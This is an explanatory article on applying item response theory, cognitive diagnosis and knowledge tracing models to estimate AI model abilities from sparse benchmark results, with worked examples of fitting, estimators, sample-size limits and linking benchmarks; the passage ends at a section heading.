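# Estimating AI capabilities from scattered evaluations with latent trait and knowledge tracing models

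## What is being estimated, and from what data

Latent trait models and knowledge tracing models are statistical methods for estimating what a person or machine can do from a record of right and wrong answers. Psychologists and education researchers developed them for students, who sit different tests in different years and skip questions. Researchers now apply some of the same methods to AI models, whose test records have similar gaps. They can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from the answers.

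For AI models, those answers come mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of items, which are individually scored questions or tasks, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a bug to fix in a real program. Developers usually report the percentage of items an AI model got right. Two percentages are comparable if both AI models answered the same items under the same conditions, but often they did not. Here are invented scores for three AI models on four benchmarks, with P the easiest and S the hardest.

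| AI model | P | Q | R | S | Average of available scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92 | 78 | 40 | – | 70 |
| B | – | – | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 90 | 74 | 38 | 12 | 53.5 |

B beats A on R, the only benchmark both were run on, and beats C on both R and S. B still has the lowest average, because nobody ran it on P or Q, where the other two did well. C was run on every benchmark and scored 90 on P but 12 on S, which suggests that S is much harder. B's 30 on S is therefore better than it looks, and B would probably have done well on P. A measurement model, a statistical model that links unobserved ability to observed answers, makes the same inference for many AI models at once. It relies on the same assumption, that whatever makes B good at R and S would also have helped it on P and Q.

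### The response matrix

Statisticians call this kind of table a response matrix. Each row is a test-taker, each column is an item (or a whole benchmark, as above), and each entry is a score. When the columns are single items, most entries are 1 for right or 0 for wrong, but an entry can also be a fraction, such as the share of ten attempts that succeeded.

Each row of a response matrix represents a test-taker, which can be a person, an AI model or a checkpoint (a copy of an AI model saved partway through training). Many AI models now work inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets them use tools and retry failed steps, so a row can also represent an AI model paired with a scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on response matrices in AI evaluation, gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 system administration tasks. Its 128 rows are pairings drawn from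 42 AI models and 31 scaffolds. An ability estimate for one of those rows describes the pairing, so it may partly reflect the scaffold.

Some response matrices are complete. In the Stanford collection, all 134 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, have a result on all 500 items. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding problems from programming competitions, has 72 AI models and 1,055 problems but only 88.8% of the entries, because older models took earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. A table that combines many benchmarks is mostly empty. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that no AI model takes every benchmark.

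The blanks have several causes. Evaluators run expensive AI models on fewer benchmarks to save money. Some benchmarks require evaluators to run the AI model on their own machines, which rules out models offered only as an online service. Evaluators also retire benchmarks once most AI models score near the top, so new models have no results on the old benchmark and old models have none on its replacement. And people skip benchmarks on which they expect an AI model to do badly. Stanford AIMS Lab lists all four as common patterns but doesn't give figures for how often each occurs.

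The reason an entry is blank affects what an analyst can safely infer from the remaining entries. If B was not tested on the easy benchmarks for lack of money, a measurement model can account for the harder items B faced. But if a developer withholds the results that were worse than the AI model's other scores would predict, the remaining entries overstate the model's ability. Adjusting for difficulty does not correct this bias unless the analyst also models how the developer chose which results to withhold.

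A complete matrix can be uninformative too. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) pointed out in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* that, in language tasks, an item can't separate systems if they all answer it correctly or all get it wrong. A benchmark made up mostly of items that every system answers correctly has a ceiling. Two AI models may score 98% and 99% on it and still differ greatly on harder work. There can also be a floor, where two models both score zero but one is much closer to its first success. A ceiling can form quickly, even on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam written as a harder successor to MMLU. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 MMLU-Pro items in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* and found that a substantial proportion had become very easy for 72 AI models dating from after June 2024.

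Faulty items make small gaps between top-scoring models even harder to interpret. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A lead of a point or two may come from such errors.

### Score and ability

A test-taker's score depends on the items as well as the test-taker, so it rises if the items are replaced with easier ones. Ability is meant to stay the same when the items change, because the measurement model puts ability and item difficulty on a common scale.

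Lalor and colleagues showed the difference with a task in which the test-taker decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose two sets of 90 sentence pairs. All five original annotators had agreed on the labels in the easier set, and only four had agreed in the harder set. About 1,000 online workers answered each set. The researchers used these answers to estimate the properties of every item, dropped the items that fitted badly, and then placed a neural network of the time on the resulting human scale.

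The network scored 87.9% on contradictions in the easier set and 78.9% in the harder one, but its estimated ability barely changed, from the 94th percentile of the workers to the 96th. Its highest score, 96.5% on the easier "follows from" items, put it at only the 45th percentile because the workers also found these items easy.

The 45th percentile estimate may be unreliable. All the "follows from" items kept after selection had difficulties at least 1.9 standard deviations below the average worker's ability, so an average worker would get nearly all of them right, and one or two mistakes could change the estimate a lot. The ceiling problem therefore affects the ability scale too. The accuracy figures also come from a larger pool of items than the ability estimates do. The contradiction result is the more convincing of the two.

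Ability is also a relative quantity. In the study by Lalor and colleagues, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the workers in that study. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) treated video games as items and game-playing programs as test-takers. They warn that all such estimates depend on which systems and which problems are in the matrix, and may change if either set changes.

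It may also be unclear what the estimated ability is an ability to do, because the calculation produces a number for any set of items, even one whose makers never said what it was for. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which roughly 22% had no definition of what they measure.

### Three families of methods

Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability by modeling the probability of a correct answer as a function of that ability and the item's properties. Georg Rasch and Frederic Lord developed much of it in the 1950s and 1960s, and large examinations such as the GRE and the TOEFL use it. The data are a matrix of responses in which many test-takers of differing ability have answered each item. Some responses can be missing, as long as the sets of items that test-takers answered overlap enough to link them all. The usual versions do not use the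 order of the answers because they treat ability as fixed during the test.

Teachers often want to know something more specific than a pupil's overall level. Cognitive diagnosis models estimate which skills on a given list a test-taker has mastered. They go back in large part to Kikumi Tatsuoka's work in the 1980s, some of which sorted pupils by the wrong rules they followed when subtracting signed numbers. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000) explains the approach with one of Tatsuoka's problems, 2½ + 4²⁄₄. A pupil can turn both numbers into improper fractions (5/2 and 18/4), rewrite the first as 10/4, add to get 28/4 and reduce to 7. This method requires adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers and converting mixed numbers.

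Besides the response matrix, this family needs a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires. Someone has to write it, ideally before writing the test, and Gierl and colleagues stress that the validity of the results depends on getting it right. In the fraction problem, for example, a pupil who adds 2 and 4, then ½ and ²⁄₄, also arrives at 7 without converting a mixed number, but under the Q-matrix the answer would wrongly count as evidence of that skill. The test also needs enough variety to tell the skills apart. With ten skills that do not depend on one another, an item could require any of 1,023 combinations.

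Knowledge tracing estimates how a learner's mastery of a skill changes over the sequence of answers used to measure it. According to the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1*, the psychologist Richard Atkinson first proposed it, and Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed it most fully. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes its use in software that taught students to write short programs. The tutor kept a running estimate of the probability that a student had learned each programming rule, and kept setting exercises until the estimate was high enough.

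Here the order of the answers is essential. For each skill, the classic method takes a time-ordered list of scored answers, counting only the first attempt at each item and usually treating a request for help as a wrong answer. A benchmark result for a finished AI model contains no such sequence, but testing a series of saved checkpoints produces one.

### First uses on machine learning systems

Item response theory reached machine learning first. After a preliminary study of a single technique, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), assembled 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories, from 15 families of methods. They treated each classifier as a test-taker and each example as an item. They explain the gain over simple averages with two examples that only 10% of classifiers get right. One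 is sorted correctly by the best classifiers overall, so it is hard and useful for telling strong classifiers from weak ones. The other is sorted correctly by a random assortment, so it may just be noise. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2019) later gave the approach a longer treatment, including curves that show how a classifier's success varies with the difficulty of the examples.

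Lalor and colleagues, also in 2016, believed they were the first to apply item response theory to natural language processing. They estimated the properties of their items from human answers, whereas the classifier studies used the classifiers' own results. A "difficult" item on their scale is therefore one that people tend to get wrong, and AI models may not get the same items wrong.

Using machines as the reference population means having fewer test-takers. Lalor and colleagues had close to 1,000 people for 90 items, whereas the Stanford collection's matrix for MMLU-Pro has 48 AI models for 12,257 items, so each item's properties must be estimated from 48 answers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had the same problem in 2016. They reached 128 test-takers partly by varying the settings of the same techniques, so their data contain less independent information than that number suggests.

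### Publishing results item by item

Much of this work depends on data that evaluators produce but do not release. An evaluator who runs an AI model on 1,000 items has 1,000 scores but commonly publishes only their average. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2026 that evaluators should release item-level records by default: the items, the test conditions, the AI model's responses and the score on each. They built OpenEval to show that this is practical. It is a repository with more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items in a single format.

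Their best example of what an average can hide comes from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. One of its tasks, meant to measure basic deduction, states for example that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which AI models succeeded on them, items with the same answer mostly ended up together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items into another, while "mouse" and "cat" items made up nearly all of the third. Differences between AI models on this task therefore reflect, at least in part, a tendency to answer with particular animals, which the averages don't show. A higher average on the task is weak evidence of better deduction, though the AI models may still have made some deductions.

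It is hard to say how rare public item-level (question-by-question) results are. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that most leaderboards for medical benchmarks publish only overall accuracy, and that some Russian-language leaderboards collect item-level submissions but keep them private. But one public dataset has item-level responses from more than 220 models that handle images and text, on over 80 benchmarks.

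Publishing test questions risks contamination, because the questions end up in training data and later AI models may recall the answers instead of working them out. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out known items more easily when the items are public, and that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or wait out an embargo. Evaluators could also publish the scores and keep the questions secret, since fitting an item response model takes only a label for each item and a record of which models answered it correctly. But scores alone would not have exposed the problem with bAbI, because finding it required reading the items.

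The other objection is the extra work. Jiang and colleagues seem right that a single release takes little work, since the responses already exist and mainly need converting, checking and uploading. They concede that pooling releases from many groups takes more, because somebody has to maintain the archive and fill gaps in its coverage. Without item-level data, an analyst can still treat each benchmark as one column of data, as the research group Epoch AI does for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability scale. But the analyst then can't see a faulty answer key, or a group of items that all reward the same habit, from the benchmark's score alone.

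## Fitting an item response model to AI test results

Item response theory has four common formulas for the probability of a correct answer, and each adds one item property to the previous one. All four use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) = 0.50, σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(3) = 0.95. In the table, θ (theta) is the ability of an AI model, and the other letters are properties of one item.

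| Formula | Chance of a correct answer | Item properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rasch, or one-parameter (1PL) | σ(θ − b) | difficulty b |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | σ(a(θ − b)) | b and discrimination a |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)) | b, a and a lower limit c |
| Four-parameter (4PL) | c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)) | b, a, c and an upper limit d |

In the Rasch formula, an AI model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when the difficulty is one unit below the ability.

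The 2PL lets items differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. An AI model one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance of success if the discrimination a is 0.5 and an 88% chance if a is 2. Items seem to differ this much in practice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formulas to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 AI models, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch restriction of equal discrimination on all eight.

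The lower limit c allows for lucky guesses. An AI model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of answering correctly. But real models don't pick evenly, and if weak models favor a particular wrong option, they may do worse than chance, which puts c below 0.25. When the model has to write its own answer, c should usually be near zero.

The upper limit d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong AI model gets the item right. In human testing, it allows for careless mistakes by able people. For AI models, a low d often points to a wrong answer key. Suppose the key to a four-option question marks a wrong option as correct. Weak AI models that guess will match the key about a quarter of the time, while strong ones will choose the true answer and be marked wrong. With a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.25 and d = 0, the chance of being marked correct falls from 22% at an ability of −1 to 3%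 at an ability of 3. Without d, the formula can only treat such an item as very hard or as nearly useless for telling AI models apart.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for errors among 20,986 items answered by 114 AI models. The value of d alone was unreliable, because a low value can also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for every AI model tested, and the fit sometimes gave a misleading value, such as 0.73 for one mislabeled item. So they fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second version fitted. Of the top 200, 95% were mislabeled, compared with 87% when they ranked by low d. Some errors were obvious, such as one benchmark's preferred answer that Japanese business etiquette expects women to take the lead in meetings. However, GPT-5.4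 decided which items counted as mislabeled by weighing the judgments of several strong AI models, so part of the 95% may reflect agreement among strong AI models.

Adding a parameter never worsens a formula's best possible fit to the data at hand, so analysts compare formulas using criteria that penalize each extra parameter. Under the more lenient criterion, AIC, the 3PL beat the 2PL on only one of the eight safety benchmarks, and the 4PL did so on none. Under the stricter BIC, neither beat the 2PL on any benchmark. But these benchmarks all score free text, so the AI models had no options to guess among, and the result doesn't settle whether multiple-choice benchmarks need the guessing parameter, c.

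### Estimating one ability

Suppose the difficulties are already known, and an AI model answers Rasch items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 right, right, wrong. For any candidate ability, the probability of this pattern is the product of three chances:

σ(θ + 1) × σ(θ) × (1 − σ(θ − 1))

The product is 0.27 at θ = 0 and 0.23 at θ = 2. It peaks at about 0.33 when θ is 0.80, so 0.80 is the maximum likelihood estimate of the ability. At that point the three chances of success are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. They add up to 2, the number of items the AI model got right.

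The precision of the estimate depends on how uncertain each answer was beforehand. An item contributes P(1 − P) of information, where P is the AI model's chance of success, so items with a 50% chance contribute the most. Here the three items contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, a total of 0.58. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total, or about 1.3, which gives a rough 95% interval of −1.8 to 3.4.

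Another AI model shows the same pattern on items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3. Each item is two units harder, so the estimate is 2.80, with the same standard error. Both AI models have an accuracy of 67%, and the gap of 2.00 between their estimates comes entirely from the difficulty of the items. The gap has a standard error of about 1.9, so three answers each can't establish which AI model is better. With a hundred times as many answers of the same kind, the standard error of each estimate would fall to 0.13 and the gap would be clear.

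Under the Rasch formula, which items an AI model got right doesn't affect its ability estimate, only how many. A model that missed the easiest of the first three items and solved the other two would also get 0.80. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, proves that among formulas that depend only on θ − b, the Rasch formula is the only one in which the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. Using accuracy as a full summary of ability on a leaderboard therefore implicitly assumes the Rasch formula.

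Under the 2PL, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If the three items had discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, from easiest to hardest, the AI model that missed the hardest item would get an ability estimate of 0.50, and the one that missed the easiest would get 1.91.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted probability, because the formulas use only the difference between ability and difficulty. An analyst therefore can't work out from the answers where zero lies. In the 2PL, 3PL and 4PL, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. The Rasch formula fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

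The analyst has to set the zero and unit of the ability scale by convention. Analysts commonly give the AI models in the matrix an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Land and Bikel did this by adding a penalty that grows as the average and standard deviation move away from those values. An ability of 0 is then the average for this group, and ratios of abilities have no meaning. Separate fits have separate zeros and units, so their abilities are not comparable until the analyst links the fits through shared AI models or shared items.

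Differences between abilities have a firmer meaning, at least under the Rasch formula. A gap of 2.00 multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on every item. Under the 2PL, the same gap multiplies them by 2.7 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 55 on an item with a discrimination of 2. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats Rasch abilities as an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, provided the formula fits, and 2PL abilities as one only by stipulation. Defenders of the 2PL reply that its scale is good enough for ranking AI models and selecting items, and that discarding items until the Rasch formula fits would waste information. The dispute matters most when someone claims that one gap is larger than another.

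### Calibration step by step

In practice the difficulties are unknown too. Calibration means estimating the item properties from the answers of many test-takers, usually together with their abilities.

Fitting begins with cleaning the response matrix. An item that every AI model gets right, or that every one gets wrong, has no finite difficulty estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items and unanswered ones, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which every generative AI model gave the same answer. To avoid near-copies, they had also chosen their 114 AI models so that no two had highly correlated records. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds a simple index for the remaining items, the average of 4p(1 − p), where p is an item's share of correct answers. An item that half the AI models solve scores 1, and one that 95%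 solve scores 0.19. The same index can be computed for AI models, with p as each model's accuracy.

The analyst then chooses a formula, fixes the scale and fits. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a simple procedure:

1. Take starting abilities from each AI model's share of correct answers, and starting difficulties from each item's.
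2. Hold the item properties still and find the abilities that best explain the answers.
3. Hold those abilities still and find the best item properties.
4. Shift and stretch the scale back to the chosen zero and unit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop moving.

Statisticians call this procedure joint maximum likelihood when each step chooses values that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Because the formula multiplies one unknown (discrimination) by another (ability), the procedure can stop at a fit that is not the best available. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) gives an example using 29 AI models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The fitted values changed with the random starting point, but the top-ranked AI models and the hardest and easiest subjects stayed the same.

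Land and Bikel reduced the risk by calibrating in two stages, since a full 4PL fit to their data would have had about 80,000 unknowns. They first estimated the abilities from 16,300 items on which success correlated positively with accuracy on the rest of the benchmark. For these items they set c to the chance rate and d to 1, and used a single discrimination for each part of a benchmark. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted all four properties for each item separately.

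When only a few AI models are tested, an item may also happen to divide them perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing. The fit then keeps improving as the item's discrimination grows, without limit. The usual remedy is a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates towards more ordinary ones.

### Four estimators

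**Marginal maximum likelihood** estimates the item properties without also estimating the abilities. It assumes the abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal curve, and picks the item properties that make the whole matrix most probable when averaged over that distribution. The analyst then computes each ability with the item properties held fixed, often using the same distribution as a prior. With little data, the prior has a large effect. In the three-item examples above, it would lower the estimates from 0.80 and 2.80 to 0.30 and 1.07. With hundreds of items, the effect is usually slight.

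This is the traditional choice in human testing, but standard software can fail on large benchmarks. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran the widely used R package mirt on results from 2,211 AI models. It worked on the benchmarks with 541 and 756 items but did not converge on the four with 1,192 to 12,032. Their method, which replaces the fitting problem with a series of simpler matrix approximations, ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

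**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) draws thousands of combinations of abilities and item properties, favoring those that fit both the answers and the priors. The spread of the draws shows the uncertainty in each estimate. The method is slow, and a run that has missed some of the plausible combinations can still produce reasonable-looking estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses three standard checks. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares several separate runs and should be close to 1. Because neighboring draws resemble each other, the effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision. The third check counts divergent transitions, which are steps where the numerical simulation broke down.

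**Variational inference** replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one, such as a separate normal curve for each unknown, and adjusts it to match as closely as possible. This turns the task into an optimization, which is much faster than sampling. Lalor, Wu and Yu used it in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) because marginal maximum likelihood would not scale to the larger datasets they planned to use. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than MCMC with the same accuracy. But when Qu and colleagues tested py-irt, a popular variational program, on simulated data, it was much less accurate than the other methods, so they left it out of their benchmark comparison. The speed of variational inference is better established than its accuracy, which may depend on the program and its settings.

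**Neural estimators** train a network to produce the abilities and item properties. The best-known example for AI benchmarks is PSN-IRT, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. One small network turns an AI model's identity into an ability, and another turns an item's identity into a, b, c and d. The 4PL formula combines these into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to bring the probabilities close to the recorded answers. The networks don't take the question text as input, so adding a new item requires retraining.

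### How good is the neural estimator?

Zhou and colleagues compared PSN-IRT with older estimators, all using the 4PL formula. They measured how often each method predicted held-out answers correctly. They also split the test data in two, ranked the AI models on each half and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Estimator | Answers predicted correctly | Kendall's τ between halves |
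| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1% | 0.970 |
| MCMC | 70.7% | 0.970 |
| Variational inference | 72.0% | 0.909 |
| VIBO (the 2020 variational method) | 71.9% | 0.970 |
| PSN-IRT | 80.0% | 1.000 |

The gain in prediction is large. The formula is the same throughout, so the gain must come from how PSN-IRT fits it, perhaps because the networks' shared weights discourage extreme values. Ranking improves very little. There are only 12 AI models, which make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.970 means that a single pair changed places.

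With only 12 AI models, there are also at most 12 right-or-wrong answers from which to estimate each item's four properties. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting the model on random subsets with 30%, 50% and 70% of the data, and the item properties correlated with those from the full fit at 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 AI models supplied the answers each time, so the check doesn't show whether 12 others would have produced the same difficulties. Their broad conclusion, that many items were too easy for the best AI models in the group, requires less precise estimates, because those models had abilities above 3 and many items had difficulties of around 1.

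PSN-IRT also gives its estimates without margins of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added them by approximating the uncertainty in the networks' final layers. Using 29,309 of the items, it could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of AI models with 95% confidence. That is surprisingly few for so much data. An accuracy measured on 29,309 items has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, and the estimated abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8. The wide margins may come more from the approximation than from real uncertainty about which AI models did better on these items.

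Researchers can use simulated data to test which estimator is right, because they choose the true values and can check whether the estimator recovers them. Real benchmark data don't allow this check, since nobody knows the true abilities. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (July 2026) simulated response matrices under three common formulas, using item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They tested marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type across 18,000 conditions. For each, they checked whether the method could run and how well it recovered rankings, predicted performance and item properties.

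No estimator was reliable in every setting. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still ran, but could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions probably held in the PSN-IRT study, where four weak AI models were deliberately added to eight strong ones. The abilities of AI models are often lopsided or clustered like this, so such failures are not rare.

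### How many AI models are enough

In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, errors in the estimated item properties shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of AI models, and errors in the estimated abilities did the same with the number of items. Going from 50 AI models to 200 would therefore halve the errors in the item properties. Because benchmarks have thousands of items but rarely have results from more than a few hundred AI models, rankings of the models tend to be more reliable than estimates of item properties.

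*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is an extreme case, with only 15 AI models. It cites a traditional rule that a stable 2PL needs at least 200 test-takers. The 2PL fit never converged, even with a penalty on unusual discriminations. The penalty limited the discriminations, but the abilities still ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The resulting ranking still correlated at 0.986 with the study's own. The Rasch formula converged and reproduced the study's ranking exactly.

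With about 100 AI models, the 2PL becomes usable with some care. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) divided 102 AI models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each half, using priors. The average rank correlation between the two halves was 0.61 for the discriminations and 0.71 for the 3PL's guessing values. The paper calls this strong agreement. The correlations are good evidence that the estimates are not just noise, but someone who picked the most discriminating items using one half of the models would miss many of the items that discriminate best in the other half.

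Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured that loss directly. They calibrated on half of their AI models, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination, and checked the same items in the other half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without priors and 68% with them. On HarmBench, a similar set, the figures were 38% and 76%. Even with priors, and in one of the larger collections of AI models, a quarter to a third of the best items' apparent discrimination was due to luck.

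### Scores that are probabilities

A right-or-wrong score discards information. Suppose two AI models both choose the correct option, one giving it a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.40. Both score 1, although the second was much less certain. If evaluators can see these probabilities, they get more information from each answer, which helps when the data cover few AI models.

Takayama and Shimizu published a way to use such scores in November 2026. Let q be the probability that the AI model gave to the correct option, and μ the chance of success under the 2PL. Each answer then contributes

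q × log μ + (1 − q) × log(1 − μ)

to the quantity that the fit maximizes. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary contribution of a right or wrong answer, so both kinds of record can go into the same fit. An AI model with both kinds still gets a single ability. The method requires μ to be correct on average but makes no assumption about how the probabilities scatter around it. Beta-IRT, a related method for following training checkpoints, does specify that scatter. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also extended item response theory from right-or-wrong marks to continuous scores.

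Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations starting with 100 AI models that had right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the estimates of item properties slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But when they started with 100 models that had probabilities, adding a few with right-or-wrong answers at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight. The size of the benefit depends on how noisy Takayama and Shimizu assumed the probabilities to be.

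They then fitted real results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,487 AI models, and Stanford's HELM project supplied right-or-wrong answers for 79. For the 22 models in both collections, the typical standard error of an ability estimate, with the item properties held fixed, was 0.13 from the probabilities and 0.50 from the right-or-wrong answers.

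However, HELM's answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the other source. An AI model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 averages 0.6 if its score is that probability, but gets full marks if it is scored on whether its most probable option is correct. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices of the most probable option, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. A large part of the gap therefore came from the type of score, and differences in prompts may account for some of the rest. The method assumes that both types of score have the same average for a given ability and item, which did not hold here.

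In the MMLU fit, many items also failed to separate AI models, even though thousands of models were tested. Of the 14,042 items, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. These included 121 of the 270 items in high school mathematics and 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics.

Option probabilities are often unavailable for current AI models. Some developers don't release them, and an AI model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to read off at the start. An evaluator can instead run each item several times and use the share of correct attempts. Repeated runs reduce noise in each AI model's record, but they don't add new test-takers, so ten runs of 20 AI models don't substitute for 200 AI models.

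### Choosing a formula and an estimator

The choice of formula depends first on whether the analyst needs to rank AI models or judge items. For ranking a dozen or two AI models that answered the same items, the Rasch formula is the sensible default. It gives the same order as accuracy, but also provides standard errors and can handle missing responses. With so few AI models, the discrimination estimates from a 2PL fit are too unreliable to interpret.

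With several dozen or more AI models, the 2PL with priors on discrimination is usually the better choice, because items differ in discrimination and the priors limit the effect of chance patterns. For multiple-choice items, the analyst can set c to the chance rate instead of estimating it for every item, as Land and Bikel did in their first stage. The 4PL is best used to find faulty items after the abilities are fixed. The analyst should read the question before relying on an item's estimated d.

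MCMC suits a small group of AI models because it shows how uncertain each estimate is, but the matrix must be small enough to run it on. If there are too many items, the analyst can run MCMC on a random sample of them and check that a faster method gives similar results on that sample. Marginal maximum likelihood is reasonable with a few hundred items and a few hundred AI models whose abilities are not badly clustered. For thousands of items, the realistic options are variational inference, a matrix method like that of Qu and colleagues, or a neural estimator, and these need the most checking.

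Two checks are worth making with any of them. The first is to split the AI models into random halves, estimate the item properties separately in each half, and compare them. Closely related AI models should go in the same half, since otherwise the estimates may agree only because both halves contain versions of the same AI model. The second is to run a small version of the July 2026 simulation by treating the fitted abilities and item properties as true, generating artificial answers for the same number of AI models and items, and fitting again. If the new fit can't recover the discriminations used to generate the answers, the original discrimination estimates are not reliable enough for choosing items.

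## Comparing AI models that took different benchmarks

An analyst can compare two AI models that have no benchmark in common if other results connect them. This is done by linking, which places results from different tests on one scale through shared test-takers or shared items. With published benchmark scores, each whole benchmark serves as an item, and the shared test-takers are AI models that took two or more benchmarks.

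Suppose AI model A scores 80% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y. AI model B scores 30% on Y, and nobody has run B on X. If each expected score p is σ(ability − difficulty), the 2PL formula with a slope (discrimination) of 1, then ability − difficulty equals the log odds of the score, log(p / (1 − p)).

1. A's 50% on Y means that A's ability equals Y's difficulty. Set both to 0.
2. A's 80% on X has log odds of 1.39, so X's difficulty is −1.39.
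3. B's 30% on Y has log odds of −0.85, so B's ability is −0.85.
4. B is therefore 0.54 above X's difficulty, and σ(0.54) gives a predicted score of 63%.

Predicting B's score on X requires two comparisons. A's scores on X and Y give the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks, and A's and B's scores on Y give the difference in ability between the models. An error in any of these three scores carries through to the prediction. For example, if A had scored 55% on Y, the prediction for B on X would be 58%. Longer chains of comparisons accumulate more of these errors.

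The assumed slope matters even more. If X had a slope of 2, the same three scores would give a prediction of 42%. A's single score on X can't show which slope is right, because any slope can fit that score if the difficulty is adjusted to match. To estimate the slope, an analyst needs scores on X from at least two AI models of different ability, and preferably many more.

Now suppose AI models C and D took only benchmark Z, which neither A nor B took. Adding 5 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulty of Z changes no predicted score. The data can show whether C is better than D, but not whether either is better than A. Software that penalizes large values in the fit may hide this problem, because it still reports abilities for all four models on one scale, even though only the penalty determines how C and D compare with A and B. Evaluators can detect the problem before fitting by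 checking whether a chain of scores connects every AI model to every other.

A weak connection causes a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic adapted the code of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for internal use and added its own benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to the online notes page *Epoch AI*, the internal and public results have so few links that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

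### The Rosetta Stone measurement model

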